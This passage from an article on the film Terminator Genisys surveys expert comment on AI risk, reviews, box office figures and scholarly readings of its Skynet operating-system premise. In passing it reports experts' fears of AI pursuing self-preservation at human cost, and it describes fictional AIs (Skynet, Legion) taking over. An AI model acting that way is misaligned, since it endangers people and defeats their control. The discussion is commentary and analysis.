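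No AI researcher seems to have examined the operating-system route in public in 2015. Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, came nearest. Gallaga (2015), in *Should we heed warnings of movies about future robots?*, accurately describes Genisys as a mass-market operating system, jokes that people should always wait a few days before a major upgrade, and asks Miikkulainen whether the scenario is likely. Miikkulainen calls the killing of all humans a "very, very unlikely course of events", arguing that people always design smart machines to serve them and would have no reason to want to replace themselves. This is reassuring about designers' intentions, but the Dysons also mean well, and the answer doesn't address the Institute's concern about machines that don't do what their designers intended.

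Two other scientists made remarks that fit the film's premise but weren't about it. Gregory Dudek, the roboticist whom Vice interviewed about the trailer, said he would sooner worry about cats and dogs taking over, and that if robots did want the world, they wouldn't need to fight anyone: "They'd just have to love us to death." Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, warned in an interview that helpful technology could grow into a threat to human existence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher* connects his warning with the new *Terminator* film and suggests that the robot overlords might enfeeble people instead of enslaving them, an idea close to Ellison's sleepwalking. Russell also spoke on a Washington panel that Medill (2015) reported the day after the film opened. At the same event, Robert Atkinson, president of the panel's sponsor,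 said that his nine-year-old daughter believed Apple's voice assistant Siri was real. Medill doesn't report either man connecting Siri with *Genisys*.

The clearest expert comment on connected devices came with the next film, *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). In Stanford CIS's *‘Terminator’ is back!*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that people have filled the world with networked cameras and phones that track their owners. This makes any attacker able to exploit them more dangerous, whether it is a robot from the future or an alien. His point would have served *Genisys* better than most of the film's own publicity, because it doesn't depend on why Skynet is hostile.

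### Effects on public opinion

The film and the warnings appeared in the same year, and each side used the other's publicity. HuffPost's partnership suggests that the marketers expected Hawking and Musk to help sell tickets. None of this coverage measured whether *Genisys* changed what anyone believed about AI. To measure that, a survey would have had to question people before and after they saw the film and compare them with people who didn't see it, because both groups had been reading about Hawking and Musk all year.

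Later claims about the series have the same weakness. The BBC's *Why Terminator*, written for *Dark Fate*, compares the films' effect on views of AI to the effect of *Jaws* on views of sharks. It quotes a Facebook researcher, Edward Grefenstette, who says of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI that "that's not going to happen". The article's reassurance rests partly on how little AI could do in 2019, when it could "just about" play Go, and that part has aged badly. On the other side, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for tracking asteroids. But a comet had also hit Jupiter, so it is hard to tell how much the films contributed, and Ord doubted that the success would carry over to other risks.

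In May 2024 Reason's *The Terminator* still argued, again without data, that the first film may have made people more afraid of AI than they should be. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complaining that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". In the same review, Schwarzenegger says that Cameron predicted the future. A National Geographic article that discusses ChatGPT and Gemini asks the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell whether chatbots are a step towards the Terminator, and she answers, "That is the big debate." The article reports that some experts expect machines that pursue their own goals, including self-preservation at the cost of human lives, sooner than the public realises. Reese describes Skynet in similar terms.

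The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to the films' subject. In January 2015 it asked for research, but in September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. It doesn't mention *Terminator*, but its main subject is the possibility that people might build a machine they can't control, which would be difficult to describe as a distraction from the real issues.

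## Reviews, box office and later readings

### What the figures measure

Most critics disliked *Genisys*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 26 per cent of 278 reviews are favourable. Rotten Tomatoes' *Critics Consensus* (2015) gave the same figure the day after the American release, so it has hardly changed in eleven years. Metacritic's average of critics' marks, which gives some publications more weight than others, is 38 out of 100, based on the 41 reviews that IMDb lists.

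Audiences were kinder than critics. Cinemagoers polled by CinemaScore on opening night gave the film a B+. That is a lukewarm grade, because people who see a fifth *Terminator* film on its first night are mostly fans, and they often give big action films a grade in the A range. On Rotten Tomatoes, where users can vote at any time, 52 per cent of more than 50,000 ratings are favourable.

The Numbers' *Terminator* page lists the film's box office as $89.8 million in the United States and Canada and $432.2 million worldwide, including $105.4 million from China. The usually quoted totals are a little higher, at $440.6 million worldwide and about $113 million from China. The Numbers reported $435.9 million worldwide in September 2015, so it must have lowered its count since then. Both worldwide totals are below the $450 million or more that the film needed to break even, according to Bloomberg.

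Reports in 2015 disagreed about whether the film had lost money. An item from 3 September 2015 on The Numbers' *Peru Box Office for Terminator* page called a worldwide total of $409.5 million "high enough to break even". A month later, The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in CinemaBlend's *The Terminator Franchise Is On Hold, Because, Of Course*, wrote that the film "still will lose money".

A rough calculation supports The Hollywood Reporter. As a rule of thumb, a studio gets about half of ticket sales in North America, a quarter in China and perhaps 40 per cent elsewhere. Even using the higher box-office totals, the studio's share would be roughly $170 million. The film cost $155 million to make, and Bloomberg estimated another $50 million to $100 million for marketing. Discs, television and streaming would have narrowed the gap, but American disc sales came to only about $27 million before shops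 took their share.

*Genisys* disappointed most in the United States, where it opened third behind *Jurassic World* and *Inside Out*, both already out for weeks. The next weekend, its takings fell by half. According to Forbes, it was the first American film to pass $400 million worldwide without reaching $100 million at home.

### Plot, casting and nostalgia

The plot drew the most complaints. Chris Nashawaty of Entertainment Weekly called it a betrayal of anyone who had spent 31 years thinking about the series. In Mind Matters' *Terminator Genisys Review, Part 4*, Gary Varner identifies a real hole in the plot. In the earlier films, John Connor knows about the time machine because his mother told him, and Skynet doesn't know that he knows. In *Genisys*, Skynet has an agent waiting beside the machine when Connor gets there. If it knew that much, it could have moved the machine, or killed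 Connor or Reese years before. Varner thinks audiences sense this problem even when they can't explain it, though that is harder to show.

Critics who discussed the casting mostly compared Emilia Clarke with Linda Hamilton, the original Sarah Connor. Christy Lemire, a former Associated Press critic, wrote that Clarke's softness made her seem like a "Muppet Babies version" of the character. Michael Sragow, in Film Comment's *Deep Focus*, was gentler about Clarke. He pointed out that Hamilton had excited audiences by turning from a frightened waitress into a fighter, whereas the new Sarah has been in training since she was nine.

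Suderman also criticized the film's nostalgia. He wrote that it restages scenes from the 1984 film and adds the liquid-metal villain of the 1991 sequel, so that it spends its first hour "essentially fighting the first two films". Schwarzenegger's old Terminator fights a digital copy of his younger self, and is losing until a younger star steps in. Suderman thought the copy was the film's best special effect. He blamed the nostalgia on a generation of filmmakers who grew up on the blockbusters of the 1980s and early 1990s and now revive the characters without the craft.

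The cultural theorist Mark Fisher made a stranger version of this complaint in a review for the British Film Institute. He took the first Terminator, all muscle and metal, as an image of factory labour, and the shape-changing T-1000 as an image of the flexible capitalism that followed. He thought the excitement of that flexibility had worn off by 2015. *Genisys* can rewrite any event, so nothing in it matters, and Fisher, without mentioning the operating system, called the film an "unintentional parable about restructuring in late capitalism".

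The favourable reviews tended to credit Schwarzenegger. Michael O'Sullivan of The Washington Post admitted that the script was full of holes but compared the star to an old wooden roller coaster that still gives a good ride. Gizmodo's reviewer called much of the film dumb and empty but enjoyed it because Schwarzenegger gave it an emotional core. Alexander Joenks at Pajiba "enjoyed the hell out of it" while other critics panned it, and Richard Lawson of Vanity Fair thought the film made "a surprisingly compelling case" for itself.

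### Judgments of the Genisys idea

Relatively few critics discussed the operating system at length, and those who did disagreed about whether it was a good idea. A low score for the film therefore doesn't reflect what critics thought of its new Skynet.

Sragow wrote that tying the end of the world to people's wish to link all their gadgets "should bring the apocalypse into 'now'", but that the film leaves "too little breathing room for any semblance of real life". He blamed the story's structure. The San Francisco scenes consist of breakouts from a hospital and a prison and a race to Cyberdyne, leaving little time to show anyone using the technology they are so keen on. This seems the fairest criticism of how the film treats its premise. A scene of an ordinary family setting up Genisys at home would have supported Ellison's argument better than another chase.

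Lemire was less impressed. She summed up the message as "the Cloud will destroy us all" but found it hard to take seriously from the company behind the film, which, she joked, would certainly never suggest ordering tickets on a smartphone. She compared the film with *Jurassic World*, which had attacked corporate greed that summer while advertising Mercedes-Benz and Samsung. The studio's partnership article in The Huffington Post is another example she could have used. But the studio's hypocrisy would not make the film's warning wrong.

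Suderman thought the idea came too late. He wrote that killer robots were old news and that "if you have an iPhone, you know that Skynet has already taken over". He was joking, but a film can't easily frighten people with something they already live with and mostly enjoy. Scott's *The Most Hated Terminator Movie Is Still Surprisingly Self-Aware* treats the same point as a strength. Scott argues that the takeover starts with phones and social media, long before Skynet wakes up, and that people stopped resisting years ago. Scott also concedes that the film spends little time on the consequences.

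Sarah Marshall came closest to rejecting the premise. In a Bitch Media review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, she argued that technology doesn't antagonise people but gives them "easy ways to indulge in laziness and cruelty". If she is right, phones can do harm without a hostile AI inside them.

The philosopher Bert Olivier took the film seriously. Writing for the South African site Thought Leader in 2015, he argued that its makers had seen something new in the craze for being connected, which could produce exactly the global system a Skynet would need. He concluded that it is sometimes wise not to be connected, and he himself carried a basic phone and left it switched off in the mountains. His best example is the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives an attack because it isn't on the network the enemy has penetrated.

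That example is a better reason to keep weapons off shared networks than to switch off a phone on a hike.

In November 2026, one Rotten Tomatoes user praised *Genisys* as "A movie for NOW, with AI taking over", while another wrote that if the film had never existed, "I would have never known."

### Hunter and Street on Silicon Valley

*Prometheus by the Bay* (Hunter and Street, 2023) groups *Terminator Genisys* with two superhero films, *Ant-Man* (2015) and *Venom* (2018), as films with a new kind of Hollywood villain, the Silicon Valley capitalist. All three are set around San Francisco, and in each a technology company unleashes something that could wipe people out. Older horror films blamed a lone scientist like Victor Frankenstein, who wanted knowledge whatever the risk. Hunter and Street argue that in the three newer films a corporation takes the risk to make money.

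Hunter and Street judge the companies by the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental thought that people should avoid an intervention if they can't know what it will do but have reason to suspect that it is dangerous. They add the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine, and so can't take responsibility for them. On their reading, Cyberdyne never asks why anyone should build such a powerful AI, because it is thinking about profit.

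In the film, Connor promises that Cyberdyne's technology will change the world. Hunter and Street trace that phrase through Apple, PayPal, Facebook and Google, and the comedy series *Silicon Valley* turned it into a running joke. Cyberdyne is now mainly a consumer business, but it still works for the armed forces, and the security services can always access its users' data. Hunter and Street compare this to Palantir, the data company that helped the Trump administration enforce its immigration policy. That happened after the film came out, so it can't have influenced the screenwriters. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American spies collecting data from technology firms would be a better comparison.

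They also quote an exchange that bears on the producers' claim. Sarah calls Genisys "a Trojan horse", and Connor replies, "These people are inviting their own extinction." This is Ellison's argument almost word for word, but Connor turns out to be working for Skynet and doesn't mean it as a warning.

The plot fits poorly with the argument about greed. In *Ant-Man*, Darren Cross chooses to sell a weapon to the highest bidder, and in *Venom*, Carlton Drake (Hunter and Street call him Cameron) chooses to experiment on unwilling people. Nobody at Cyberdyne makes a similar choice. Connor, a machine from the future, writes the crucial code to bring about Skynet, not to make money. Hunter and Street acknowledge that he "hoodwinks his employers", yet they conclude that male capitalists cause all the problems in the three films, and that Connor's transformation, like Cross's and Drake's, follows a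 quest for money and power. This is wrong about Connor, because Skynet converted him by force.

Hunter and Street's argument about precaution is stronger. They mention that Connor's code is so complex that even the best software engineers can't decipher it. Cyberdyne is about to put this program on a billion people's devices and connect it to the country's defences, which would be reckless whoever had written it. Even without knowing that Connor is a machine, the Dysons could know that nobody understands his work. The sabotage therefore doesn't fully clear the company, though the film never holds the Dysons responsible.

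### The Oracle connection

The choice of headquarters complicates the critique further. Hunter and Street put the resemblance to Oracle's campus down to family ties, since Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is the father of both David Ellison and Megan Ellison, an executive producer. The film borrowed the design and, as far as their account goes, did not shoot there. (They call Larry Ellison Oracle's chief executive, but he had given up that post in September 2014.)

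The simplest explanation is probably that the family had a suitably futuristic campus to offer, though the choice can also be read as satire, since a son put his father's office at the centre of the apocalypse and then blew it up. Oracle is an odd target for a film about consumer gadgets because it sells mostly databases and business software. It does suit the other half of Cyberdyne's business, since its first customer was the CIA.

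Hunter and Street concede that none of the three films offers a radical critique of Silicon Valley, because all of them depend on big studios and mainstream audiences. They see the films as expressing Hollywood's fear that the technology industry will replace it at the centre of American culture. This reading fits *Venom* well, since its hero is a journalist in a dying trade, but it fits *Genisys* less well because its producer belonged to both industries. Ten years later the distinction between the two industries had almost disappeared, when Skydance took over Paramount in August 2025 with Larry Ellison's backing and David Ellison became head of the combined company.

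### Cameron, the sequels and Legion

James Cameron was the producers' most valuable supporter before the release. In a promotional featurette that Film Comment describes, he presented *Genisys* as the only sequel that measured up to his own two films and said it had "reinvigorated" the series. Sragow was suspicious, remembering that in 2003 Cameron had described the third film "in one word: great". His suspicion proved justified in 2017, when Cameron took the praise back and explained that he had supported the film out of friendship with Schwarzenegger.

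Cameron didn't take back the idea, though. Scott quotes him in the same year saying that anyone who doubts the machines have won should look around a restaurant or an airport lounge, where every person is "enslaved to their device". Scott suggests this may be why Cameron loves *Genisys*. But Cameron was talking about what *Terminator* means in general, and his opinion of this film had already changed or was about to.

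Paramount had scheduled the two sequels for May 2017 and June 2018. The first would have followed Connor after his conversion and given Danny Dyson a larger part, so it might have dealt with Cyberdyne's responsibility. The trilogy would also have revealed who sent Pops. The plans were on hold by October 2015, and Paramount took the first sequel off its calendar in January 2016. Emilia Clarke later said she was relieved. "No one had a good time," she recalled of the production. The story continued in *Terminator Genisys: Future War* (2017), a mobile strategy game.

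The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes *Genisys* as a reconfiguring of the series that was almost certain to obliterate the earlier films in the market. But the rights returned to Cameron, who produced *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) with David Ellison as a direct sequel to *Terminator 2*, ignoring everything made in between, including *Genisys*. In *Dark Fate*, Sarah Connor has prevented Skynet for good, but people build another hostile AI, called Legion.

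Legion was designed for cyberwarfare. It takes over computers around the world, people try to stop it with nuclear weapons, and it then hunts the survivors. The series had gone back to an AI built for war and dropped Ellison's consumer premise, so the public doesn't install Legion or look forward to its launch.

Phones still matter in *Dark Fate*, but only as a way of finding people. Legion's Terminator tracks its target through networked cameras and devices, and Sarah keeps her phone in a foil crisp packet to block the signal. Critics preferred the film to *Genisys*, but dropping the operating system didn't bring audiences back, and the film took only about $261 million worldwide.
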